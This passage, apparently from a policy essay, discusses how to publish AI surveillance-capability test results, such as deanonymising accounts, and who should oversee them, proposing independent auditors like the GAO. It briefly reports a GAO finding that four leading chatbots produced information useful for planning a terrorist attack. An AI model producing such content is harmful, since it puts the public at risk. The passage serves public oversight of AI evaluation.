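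Testers could make their results much less useful as advertising by leaving out the models' names. They could announce that the best models now identify the owners of, say, 60% of anonymous accounts in a test with 100,000 possible owners, and explain which precautions reduce that figure. They would not have to publish the test items, the methods or a ranking. Someone deciding whether to rely on an anonymous account for privacy needs to know that the ability exists more than which model has it. A company could still boast that it had come first, but customers could not check this against an official ranking.

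Names matter more to someone who has to check what a police force is using. Testers could give the full results to a body that neither builds the models nor wants to use them for surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments. These centres should be independent of AI developers because they do not rely on them for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they are less suited to judging whether the government itself is becoming too powerful.

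Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is more independent of the likely users. In November 2026 it reported that four leading chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). It could investigate surveillance abilities in the same way and tell Congress which agencies had access to them. To investigate a model before its release, it would need the kind of early access that the June order arranges for the agencies it would be checking.
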